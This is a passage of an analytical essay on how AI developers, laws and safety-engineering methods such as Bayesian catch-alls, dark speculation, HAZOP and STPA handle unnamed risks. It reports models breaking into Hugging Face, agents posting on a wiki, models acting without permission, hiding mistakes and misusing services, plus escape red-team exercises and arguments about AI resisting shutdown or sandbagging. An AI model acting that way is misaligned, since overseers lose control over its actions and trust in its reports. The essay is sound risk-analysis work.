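The study can't show whether Cohere's policy is a mistake. Its criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and wanted developers to look for unknown risks. Campos is also an author of the study. A company would score zero whether it had deliberately rejected such a search or never thought about it. The scores are good evidence of how rarely companies commit to such a search, but they don't measure whether it would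 find anything.

The scores are also based on companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues warn that commitments may not reflect practice, that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that the scoring involved subjective judgement. OpenAI's 2023 promise would presumably have earned some credit on this criterion even if the company had done nothing to keep it. Another company could run open-ended red teams every month and score nothing because its framework didn't mention them.

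The study is from 2025, so it doesn't cover the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 or anything OpenAI has published since then.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 now gives these documents legal weight. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and, according to Stelling and colleagues, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. They add that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to search continually for unknown unknowns would be awkward under such a law because it would be hard to show that the developer had kept it. A cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving it out, so the law may lead developers to promise less even as it makes them take their promises more seriously.

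SB 53 has its own list. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In addition, the model has to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
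- evade the control of its developer or user.

The three conditions cover many unspecified routes to harm. Theft counts however the model carries it out, and so does evading control, even by a method no legislator has imagined. The conditions cover far fewer unspecified kinds of harm. If a hospital relied on a model's faulty dosage table and 60 patients died, the death toll would be high enough, but none of the three conditions would obviously apply.

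In law, "foreseeable" usually covers what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated, which can include threats that this particular developer never thought of. A developer that doesn't look for threats therefore can't safely assume that those it missed were unforeseeable.

New York's legislature took a similar approach in the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered CBRN weapons and crimes committed by a model without meaningful human intervention. Unlike California's law, it didn't limit those crimes to a short list. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

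Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for other risks that their model could create, starting from five broad types that don't name a specific threat: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. They then work out which of these risks are serious and widespread enough to count as "systemic".

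The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's capabilities, and emergent properties (abilities or tendencies that nobody deliberately built in). But it presents this testing as a way to understand a systemic risk that the developer is already assessing. The testing is therefore better suited to finding new ways a known harm could occur than to finding new harms, although a tester who finds a new harm can still report it. A recital, part of the Code's introductory text, appeals to the precautionary principle where data are too scarce or poor for a complete assessment. It asks signatories to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, which can help with a danger that is already growing but is less useful for one that has left no evidence.

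OpenAI's response to these laws shows that a legal list can change which threats a company's framework covers. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, describing the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework uses the same four categories as the EU Code. This brings harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, back into an OpenAI framework a year after the company moved persuasion out of one.

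OpenAI still has no settled way to assess manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand. For the other three categories, the company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm. So far, its assessment of manipulation is much less detailed than its assessment of cyberattacks, where it grades models by what they can do. A law can thus make a developer take responsibility for a harm before anyone has a good test for it.

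Some of the new framework doesn't depend on categories. OpenAI describes an incident plan that takes reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. A user can report something strange without knowing which category it belongs to.

### The rewrite of 2026

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and most of the text dated from 2023. The company had recently disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but it said its new safety measures were not just a reaction to that. Two weeks later, when it judged Astra to be at the Critical level, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

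In the meantime, OpenAI has added practices that depend less on a list of threats. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in early September the company promised to publish rules for reporting misaligned behaviour, after outside researchers found that its agents had been posting on a disused wiki. The company has since adopted them. *أوبن إيه آي تتعهد بكشف انحرافات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, describes a framework for disclosing unexpected or worrying behaviour even if OpenAI hasn't found the cause or fully fixed the problem.

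OpenAI disclosed six cases with the announcement, including models acting without permission, hiding mistakes and using online services in unauthorized ways. The company stressed that these were individual cases and didn't necessarily show how often its models behave like this. That caution is reasonable, since no one can estimate the rate from six cases the developer chose.

OpenAI also now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says these documents would ideally be safety cases, which are organized arguments, backed by evidence, about how much risk a system poses. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those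 for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Aircraft safety cases can draw on decades of experience with similar aircraft, but developers have less experience to draw on when a model can do new things, and unnamed threats are most likely to come from those new abilities.

By November, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on containing its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, the others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. OpenAI cuts off live internet access during frontier training and monitors its frontier models whenever employees use them with tools. It also tests its defences by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

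In these exercises, OpenAI specifies the outcome and lets the attacking models find a route to it. It doesn't need a list of possible escape routes, because a model that reaches the internet has shown that one exists. However, a future model may find a route that the attacking models missed. The exercises also cover only dangers that involve escape, so they can't reveal whether a model harms its users while staying within its permissions.

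## Assigning probability to possibilities nobody has described

OpenAI's escape exercises can show that a way out exists, but insurers, regulators and boards dividing a safety budget usually want a probability too. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for estimating catastrophic losses from AI, distinguishes two reasons why nobody may be able to supply one. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list what might happen but can't say how likely each event is. Under radical uncertainty, a term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, people can't even list the events. The chance that a novice uses AI to make a biological weapon is an example of the first, and unspecified routes and harms are examples of the second.

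### "Something else" as a hypothesis

Philosophers of science faced this problem long before AI developers did. In the Bayesian approach, a scientist gives each rival theory a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. The probabilities must add up to one, which makes sense only if the true theory is on the list. The usual fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on this list". Steele and Stefánsson report in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that Abner Shimony was an early advocate of this kind of idea in 1970, and that John Earman later considered a version in which the catch-all is the single hypothesis that every theory proposed so far is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give a medical example, in which a newly discovered disease moves out of the catch-all and becomes a separate possible cause of a patient's symptoms.

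The catch-all becomes awkward when new evidence arrives. Suppose a company finds that one of its servers has been sending data to an unknown address. Investigators assign a probability of 0.6 to faulty software (A), 0.3 to an intruder (B) and 0.1 to something else (the catch-all). Then they learn that the traffic stopped an hour before a scheduled audit. They think this had a probability of 0.1 if the software was faulty and 0.2 if there was an intruder. These two numbers are called likelihoods.

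To update, they multiply each starting probability by its likelihood. Faulty software gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and an intruder gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds between them have moved from 2:1 to 1:1. The catch-all gets 0.1 × L, where L is the probability that the traffic would stop before the audit if the cause were something else. Nobody knows L, because it depends on what the something else is. The new probability of the catch-all is

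0.1L / (0.12 + 0.1L)

| L | Faulty software | Intruder | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.13 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 45% |

Depending on L, the same evidence can therefore eliminate the catch-all or make it the most likely explanation. The catch-all's probability stays roughly the same only if L is about 0.13.

The odds are 1:1 in every row, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, recommends settling for such comparisons. They suit a scientist choosing between two theories, but they don't help the company much, because two explanations can be equally likely and both wrong, and someone worried about unnamed threats wants to know how probable the catch-all is.

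Another response is to give the catch-all a low starting probability. In an old debate among statisticians that *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces, one speaker argues that a "something else" hypothesis works if you can tell yourself "in good faith" that it is rather improbable. For example, if the investigators had started the catch-all at 1% and kept the other two hypotheses at 2:1, no value of L could have raised it above about 7%. But the dispute about frontier AI is over whether anyone can say in good faith that the catch-all is improbable.

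Even a small catch-all can affect the calculation. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) argues that the leading rivals to a theory can account for nearly all the probability that it is false, yet be a poor guide to how likely the evidence would be if it were false. If the investigators ignore the catch-all, they will estimate a 0.2 chance that the traffic would have stopped before the audit if the software wasn't faulty. With the catch-all included, the chance could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.4.

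Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, avoid false precision by giving the catch-all a set of probabilities instead of one. The investigators would then report a range from 0 to 45%, which doesn't overstate what they know but is too wide to base a budget on. They could narrow it by partly describing the causes they can't name. L is high if most of those causes would involve someone who knew about the audit, and low if most would involve equipment that couldn't respond to it. Even a vague description is often enough to rule out part of the range, so it makes sense to ask experts what an unknown cause would probably have in common with known ones before asking them for a probability.

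### When somebody describes a new possibility

Now suppose the investigators began with only two explanations, and gave faulty software a probability of two thirds and an intruder one third. A colleague then suggests that an AI model on the server is sending the data itself. This adds a possibility to their list, which philosophers call awareness growth. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this change, because it applies to learning that a possibility already on the list is true.

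In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it, which they called reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as a condition on any two events E and F that were already under consideration:

new P(E) / new P(F) = old P(E) / old P(F)

So if the investigators give the new explanation 10%, the other two share the remaining 90% in their old proportion, at 60% and 30%. The rule doesn't determine how much the new explanation should get. Giving it 70% and leaving the others 20% and 10% would also satisfy the rule.

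Wenmackers and Romeijn use the same rule when there is already a catch-all. They split the old catch-all into the new theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios among the older theories fixed. But if each new theory gets its probability from the catch-all, less is left for later ones, even though a run of surprises is normally a reason to expect more.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule can't hold in general. Suppose you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning your surprise party, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now reasonably seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship. Special relativity similarly changed how confident physicists were in rival claims about the speed of light a moving observer would measure.

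Those are cases of expansion, in which someone adds an item to the list. Steele and Stefánsson also have a counterexample for refinement, in which an existing item splits. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy when you realise that the difficulty of the language also matters. You expect easy language because you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You now consider a thriller more likely relative to a comedy than you did before, although nobody has told you anything about the film.

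Defenders of the rule can split each story into two steps. First the new possibility is added and the old ratios stay the same, and then ordinary learning changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* likewise separates the expansion of awareness from the conventional updating that may come with it. Steele and Stefánsson think the second step is artificial because nothing prompts it. They keep the rule for cases where the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing the old ones.

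On either account, the final probabilities in a risk assessment can change a lot, and nobody can calculate the change in advance. A developer therefore can't finish estimating the named threats and add the unnamed ones later. When testers first realised that a model might underperform on purpose, they had a new item to add to the list. They also had a reason to reconsider every low score they had relied on, and the estimates that depended most on those scores could change the most.

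### Expecting to be surprised

People often know that their list of possibilities has gaps, which economists call awareness of unawareness. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that later work by Karni and Vierø covers the discovery of a new outcome, while its own model covers the discovery of a new object or state of the world. This resembles the difference between an unspecified harm and an unspecified route to harm. Probabilities are also easier to estimate in the paper's setting than in most, because someone who draws objects repeatedly can see how often a new kind appears, which is the basis of Good–Turing estimates.

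Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person needs a catch-all. Chloé de Canson has argued that rationality requires one. Steele and Stefánsson reply that defining "everything else" requires access to the full set of possibilities, some of which, by assumption, you can't articulate. They admit that this objection may rule out too much, since people reason with vague propositions all the time.

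In their 2021 book *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson answer with a more modest "subjective" catch-all, a broad class of possibilities that a person suspects and may later be able to describe. For example, someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies.

The book applies this to cooling the planet with stratospheric particles. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every case she can describe and still refuse overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those cases have a total probability of 0.9 and that going ahead in them is better than refusing by 10 units. The catch-all has a probability of 0.1, and she expects going ahead to be worse by 100 units there. The expected gain from going ahead is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she refuses. If she expected it to be worse by only 80 units in the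 catch-all, the expected gain would be +1 and she would go ahead.

Steele and Stefánsson use this reasoning mostly in reverse, to infer from a decision-maker's choices what she must think of the catch-all. This shows that her caution is consistent, but not that her numbers are right. For the numbers, Steele and Stefánsson look to experience. People have more reason to expect surprises in new or complex situations, and a policymaker might judge the catch-all to be bad because unforeseen effects of major technologies have been bad in the past. Surprises can also be good. For example, people go to film festivals partly to discover genres they have never heard of. So a developer who relies on the history of technology would have to decide which technologies resemble a frontier model and count their good surprises as well as their bad ones.

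Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events*, also relies on resemblance. He treats "an unforeseen event occurs" as one of the possible events in a decision and gives similar utilities to similar events. This is reasonable for a new route to a known harm. A new kind of cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity, for example, will do about as much damage as an old kind that does the same. The approach is much less helpful for an unspecified harm, because nobody knows which known harms it resembles.

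You can also check the probability of the catch-all, using what Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Reflection. If the only change will be that you become aware of more possibilities, your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. Suppose you are planning a trip to the beach and give sunny weather a probability of 0.4, cloudy weather 0.4 and weather you have overlooked 0.2. If you think you are equally likely to end up at 0.1 or 0.5 for the overlooked weather, the average is 0.3, so 0.2 is too low.

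The principle doesn't produce a specific probability, and it applies only when you can form an expectation about how your estimate will change. But if a company has had to raise its estimate of "other risks" after each of its last five models, and expects to raise it again after the next one, it should raise the estimate now.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues would rather shrink the catch-all than assign it a probability. They want institutions to write detailed stories about catastrophes that haven't happened and to have insurance experts price them. They think this would counter the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

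The US government already has insurers estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them. In one scenario it sent them, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137 explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sketch an attack on the New York subway with a nerve agent that a model helped to design.

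They sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". Each round of speculation moves one from the unimagined group to the imagined group:

1. An agency writes a story about a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for catastrophes that have already happened.
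4. It publishes the story and the new total, then starts again.

The mathematics comes from insurance. Losses build up partly through small, continuous changes and partly through sudden jumps, and the method deals only with the jumps. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. The estimate that comes out of the process adds up these products for the observed and imagined catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues compare it with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history and picks up only a fraction π of the imagined risk. The analyst's total is too low by

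(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, suppose the underwriters expect a certain catastrophe once in 50 years at a cost of $10 billion, which is an average loss of $200 million a year. An analyst who accounts for only a quarter of that will underestimate the loss by $150 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's shortfall against the speculators' estimate, not the true risk, and they assume that the analyst can't estimate the imagined losses better than the speculators can. Their formula therefore shows how much the analyst leaves out if the speculators are right, but it can't show whether they are right. If the catastrophe really happens once in 500 years, for example, the true expected loss is $20 million a year, and the analyst's $50 million is much closer to it than the speculators' $200 million.

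Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes. In one version of the model, the underwriters misjudge the losses, but their errors average out to zero, so the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. They also consider "hyperanxiety", in which an inflated estimate leads a regulator to ban something. Their remedy is to keep the underwriters separate from the storytellers, so that the underwriters can say that a frightening story is very unlikely. This is sensible, but the model assumes that the underwriters are skilled. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for an event that never happened can't be checked against reality.

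The level of detail in a scenario creates another difficulty. A bombing at one particular street corner on one particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening. The scenario matters as an example of a wider class of attacks, and someone has to decide how wide that class is. If the classes are too narrow, the total will be far too low, and if they overlap, the total will include some losses twice. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details matter for estimating frequency and severity, but they don't settle the question.

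They are candid about other weaknesses:

- The model treats catastrophes as independent, but one attack can lead to others, and a power failure can spread to transport and finance.
- Storytellers may favour events that resemble familiar ones or make for good drama.
- A misaligned AI system might deliberately choose harms that people haven't imagined. Some stories might therefore have to stay secret, and fewer people could then learn from them.

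The estimate never covers the unimagined group. Carpenter and colleagues leave it out of the comparison because neither analyst can see it. They warn in a footnote that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what is left, while someone who never speculates may naively assume that it is very large. Their rule for when to stop has the same gap. Under that rule, a government should continue while the expected benefit of another round exceeds its cost, but that benefit depends on what the government expects the next unimagined catastrophe to be like.

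The stories may be more useful for preparing for threats than for estimating their probability. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a step at which someone could have prevented the loss. In the subway story, a suspicious request to the model could prompt the authorities to check laboratories for the materials. A government can act on that without trusting anyone's probability estimate. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the method, and they suggest trying speculation to find out whether it is worthwhile.

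### Estimating the remainder directly

Forecasters can also estimate the remaining risk directly, without describing specific scenarios. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at about one in 30 over the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. He put the risk from AI that doesn't share human goals at one in ten, and the risk from all sources together at one in six.

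Ord can give a figure because he, like Shevlane and colleagues, defines the outcome by how bad it is. In support, he points out that scientists asked for a list of risks in 1930 would have missed most of those in his book. This is a good reason to think today's list is incomplete too, but a much weaker reason to choose his figure of one in 30 over one in 300, because the risks those scientists would have missed haven't destroyed humanity. Ord himself says his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of one in ten to one in 90.

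Nobody can check the figure against a series of similar centuries either. Its main use is to make a judgement explicit. A government that spends nothing on unforeseen risks is acting as if the figure were close to zero, or as if money couldn't reduce it, and the government can now say which it believes. But the figure covers all human technology and only the very worst outcomes, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a particular model.

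### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, takes a different approach, which is to predict an outcome without describing the steps that lead to it. In a 2008 essay, he observed that he couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker player but could predict that Kasparov would win. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know which way the car will turn at any junction but can be fairly sure where it will end up. Applied to AI, the argument is that people can expect to lose to a much more capable opponent without knowing how.

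Chess players can estimate the probability of an outcome without anyone having described the moves that would lead to it. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points. The formula uses only the gap between the two ratings, which are calculated from the results of earlier games, and no information about openings or tactics.

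But it depends on conditions that chess players can take for granted. Both players want to win, the rules define winning, and they have played many earlier games under the same rules. Much of this is also true of OpenAI's escape exercises, and the company can count how often its models succeed. If a new model beats the defences nine times in ten, another escape wouldn't be surprising, whatever route it takes.

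Even for a known goal, greater ability doesn't guarantee success. Kasparov would probably lose to a competent club player if he started without his queen and both rooks. Developers can try to put a model at a similar disadvantage, for example by removing its network connection. Unlike chess players, they can also intervene partway through, by switching off the machine. How much these measures help against a model far more capable than its developers is uncertain, because no one has a record of such cases.

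The argument helps less when nobody knows the goal. If you trust a friend's driving but don't know where he is going, you can predict only that he will probably get there. Yudkowsky and others partly answer this by arguing that a wide range of goals would give a capable AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. If so, people can predict a struggle over control without knowing the AI's ultimate goal. But loss of control is already a named harm, so this prediction leaves only the route to it unspecified.

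Some harms don't involve an adversary. Users can become dependent on a chatbot that has no goal of making them so. Before anyone had named that harm, forecasters had no goal from which to predict it, no record of earlier cases, and no agreement about what would count as a bad outcome.

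## How safety engineers search for hazards without a list

Engineers who design chemical plants and aircraft start looking for unknown dangers before anyone has given them a probability. They divide a design into pieces on paper and ask the same few questions about each piece. Slides from NASA (2024) call hazard analysis a "guided human enumeration", which is a good description, because the method supplies only the questions and people have to think of the answers.

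Some safety methods need a named danger to start from. In fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, analysts start from a known hazard and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) contrasts this with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each component can fail and work forwards to the effects of each failure. They don't need a list of hazards, but they can easily miss an accident in which every component works.

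### Guide words in a chemical plant

The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A HAZOP has roughly five steps:

1. Choose which part of the plant to study, and assemble a team of people who know how it works.
2. Divide the plant diagram into small parts, such as a single pipe.
3. Write down what each part should do.
4. Combine that intention with each of a set of guide words, and ask what could cause the resulting deviation and what would follow from it.
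5. Record the dangers and recommend changes.

Suppose a pipe should carry an ingredient from a storage tank into a reactor at 100 litres a minute. The team might fill in the table like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing flows | The reactor's other ingredient builds up and reacts violently when the flow resumes |
| More | 150 litres a minute | The reaction produces more heat than the cooling system can remove |
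| Less | 50 litres a minute | Unreacted material contaminates the product |
| Reverse | The reactor's contents flow back into the tank | The reaction starts in the tank, which has no cooling |
| Other than | A different liquid flows | An unplanned reaction, because a driver filled the tank with the wrong chemical |

Few people would mention a runaway reaction if asked what could go wrong in a storage tank. A HAZOP team thinks of it because "reverse" is one of the guide words, so the team has to consider what reverse flow would do in the pipe connected to the tank. The guide words are also a list, but they list ways a process can depart from its intended operation, and the same words apply to thousands of different pipes.

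The method therefore depends on the third step. "Reverse" makes sense for a pipe because the flow has an intended direction, and "more" makes sense because somebody chose 100 litres. The team also usually considers one deviation in one part at a time, so it can easily miss an accident that requires two small deviations at opposite ends of the plant.

### Asking who controls what

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s for systems that rely heavily on software. Its main guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). STPA treats safety as a matter of control. In a heated house, for example, the thermostat is a controller, switching on the boiler is a control action, and the temperature reading is feedback. If the thermostat hangs above a radiator, the bedrooms can freeze even though the thermostat and boiler both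 work correctly.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the work into four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts name the outcomes they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, they ask whether it would be dangerous if it were absent, if somebody gave it, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.
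4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out how each dangerous case could come about.

Instructors at a workshop of the computing association USENIX (2025) advised that descriptions of losses should leave out low-level details and causes. Analysts who write "a patient dies" rather than "a patient dies because a pump fails" can look for any route to the death, including routes no one has specified, instead of focusing on pumps.

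### An AI agent that books hospital maintenance

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance for its medical equipment. The analysts start with one loss, physical harm to a patient, and write down the one hazard they all think of, a device that is still in use when it is overdue for maintenance.

Next they draw the control structure. The head of medical engineering tells the agent how often each type of device needs a service. The agent chooses the day and instructs the technicians, who collect the device, service it and return it to the ward. The agent gets feedback from the technicians' service records and the devices' usage logs.

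For the instruction "collect this device for service", the analysts answer the four questions:

| The instruction is | Dangerous case |
|---|---|
| Absent | A device stays in use after its service is due |
| Given | A device leaves a ward that needs it |
| Mistimed | A device leaves before its replacement arrives |
| Of the wrong duration | The booking lasts three days for a one-hour job, and the ward goes without |

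A missing instruction leads to the hazard the analysts started with. The other answers all lead to a hazard nobody had listed: a ward lacks a device it needs. The analysts add this hazard and ask what could cause it.

The hospital has told the agent to disrupt the wards as little as possible, so the agent picks devices that the logs show are idle. A defibrillator on a quiet ward might go unused for weeks because it is kept for emergencies, but its log looks just like that of a device nobody wants. A nurse on the team adds that when her ward's defibrillator is away, the staff borrow one from the ward next door. But the agent has good reason to send for both defibrillators on the same morning, since both are idle and one technician can service them in a single visit. Neither ward would then have a defibrillator if a patient's heart stopped.

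Nothing has broken in this story. The logs are accurate, the agent follows its instructions and the technician is on time. An FMEA team would consider how the logs, the agent or the technician might fail, and might never think of this case. (The car industry has a separate standard, SOTIF, for hazards in automated driving that don't involve a fault.)

The analysts can then turn the danger into a requirement that the agent must not send for a defibrillator unless another stays within reach of the ward. They can also supply the missing feedback by having wards mark the equipment they keep for emergencies.

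They didn't need a list of threats to get this far, but they needed two other things. One was a control structure that matched the real hospital. If they had drawn it from the software documentation, they would have missed the borrowing arrangement and seen the problem as one ward briefly losing one device. The nurse knew about the arrangement, so the result depended partly on somebody inviting her.

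The analysts also had to decide which losses to look for, and they chose only physical harm. Suppose the usage logs contain patients' names, and the technicians forward the logs to the manufacturer. The analysts would have no reason to mark that arrow on the diagram as dangerous. They could have chosen a broader loss, such as "anything a patient would reasonably object to", but then they would have to imagine what patients might object to, and the four questions don't help much with that.

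STPA is therefore much better suited to finding unspecified routes to harm than unspecified harms. It can help with a harm nobody has named if someone has described a loss broadly enough to include it.

### A trial with 21 students

A worked example can make any method look good, so it helps to compare several methods on the same system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a trial at the University of Stuttgart in late 2014, with 21 students in three groups of seven. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA, applying each method to a different system.

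The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours for the analysis. They didn't know the researchers' hypotheses. At the end of each session, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software. A requirement for the train might be that the doors must not open while it is moving.

| Average per method | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
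| Share of all reported types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

"All" here means everything the students reported using any of the three methods. There was no independent list of what they should have found, so the 44% is not a share of the real dangers. A danger that all three groups missed doesn't appear in the figures.

The figures also don't show how much each method found that the others missed. The three shares of requirements add up to 100%, which could mean that no two methods produced the same requirement, or that the researchers counted a repeated requirement each time it appeared. If they counted repeats, the share each method found alone is smaller than its reported share by an unknown amount. The shares of types add up to far more than 100%, so the methods overlapped in the kinds of problem they found.

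The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but they come from only nine lists, three for each method. The count may also favour STPA, because its users can turn almost any unsafe control action into a requirement by writing "must not" in front of it, and the extra requirements aren't necessarily important. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA less efficient because it took longest, but its users reported slightly more requirements per hour than the FMEA users did.

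Other comparisons have had mixed results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a 2014 case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which Leveson and colleagues found that STPA identified hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson invented STPA, so she was not a neutral judge. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and found that the two methods gave similar results.

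### Flaws in aircraft that were already flying

Comparing an analysis with real accidents would be more convincing. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project that did this, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Specialists from American, European and Brazilian regulators, NASA and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to aircraft systems that had already passed certification. A separate team collected records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, and the specialists saw the records only after finishing their analysis.

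One system was software that shuts down an engine if it gets stuck at high thrust while the pilots are abandoning a takeoff. If the software fails to send the shutdown command, the aircraft could run off the runway. But the command is also dangerous in flight, so the specialists asked what could cause the software to register a flying aircraft as being on the ground.

*Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) reports that the specialists found several ways for software to shut down both engines. One required two failures, and another required only one. A third required no failure, because in certain conditions three systems would together shut down both engines if the pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual.

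The service records contained two matching events. In 2016, the engine-protection software shut down both engines of an aircraft, which caused only delays. It happened again in 2018, when an aircraft landed safely but got stuck on the runway because the crew couldn't restart the engines. Maintenance staff couldn't find the problem, since no component had failed. vanHoudt and Thomas say that the flaws behind both events exactly matched the ones the specialists had found without knowing about either.

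This is better evidence than the student trial because real shutdowns confirmed the flaws. It also bears directly on unspecified routes, since the certification teams knew that losing both engines was dangerous and still missed these ways of losing them. But we can't calculate a success rate from two matches without knowing how many flaws the specialists missed. The specialists were also taking a second look at an aircraft that had already been through one safety assessment, and a fresh team using another method might have found something too.

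The participants liked STPA, and 69% thought it would catch the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, while 6% disagreed and the rest didn't answer. These ratings may be biased, because the report's lead author, Thomas, also co-wrote the handbook, and the participants had just completed a course in the method. It is much harder to explain the engine shutdowns by such bias.

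### Google's experience

Google has used STPA on systems made entirely of software. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by USENIX, describes a program that monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. Lowering a quota is dangerous if it leaves the service with less capacity than it needs.

Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated new quotas, and less to where it got the usage figures. In 2021, wrong figures led it to schedule a large cut for an important service. The program waited several weeks before applying the cut so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a notice. The cut then took effect and caused a major outage. An STPA diagram has an arrow for each piece of feedback, so it would prompt analysts to ask about both the wrong usage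 figures and the missing notice.

Google says it has found hundreds of such scenarios and fixed problems before they caused an outage, and that each analysis takes only weeks of engineering time. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, recommends that AI companies try STPA on a small scale. He cites a 2021 Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents had they been discovered earlier.

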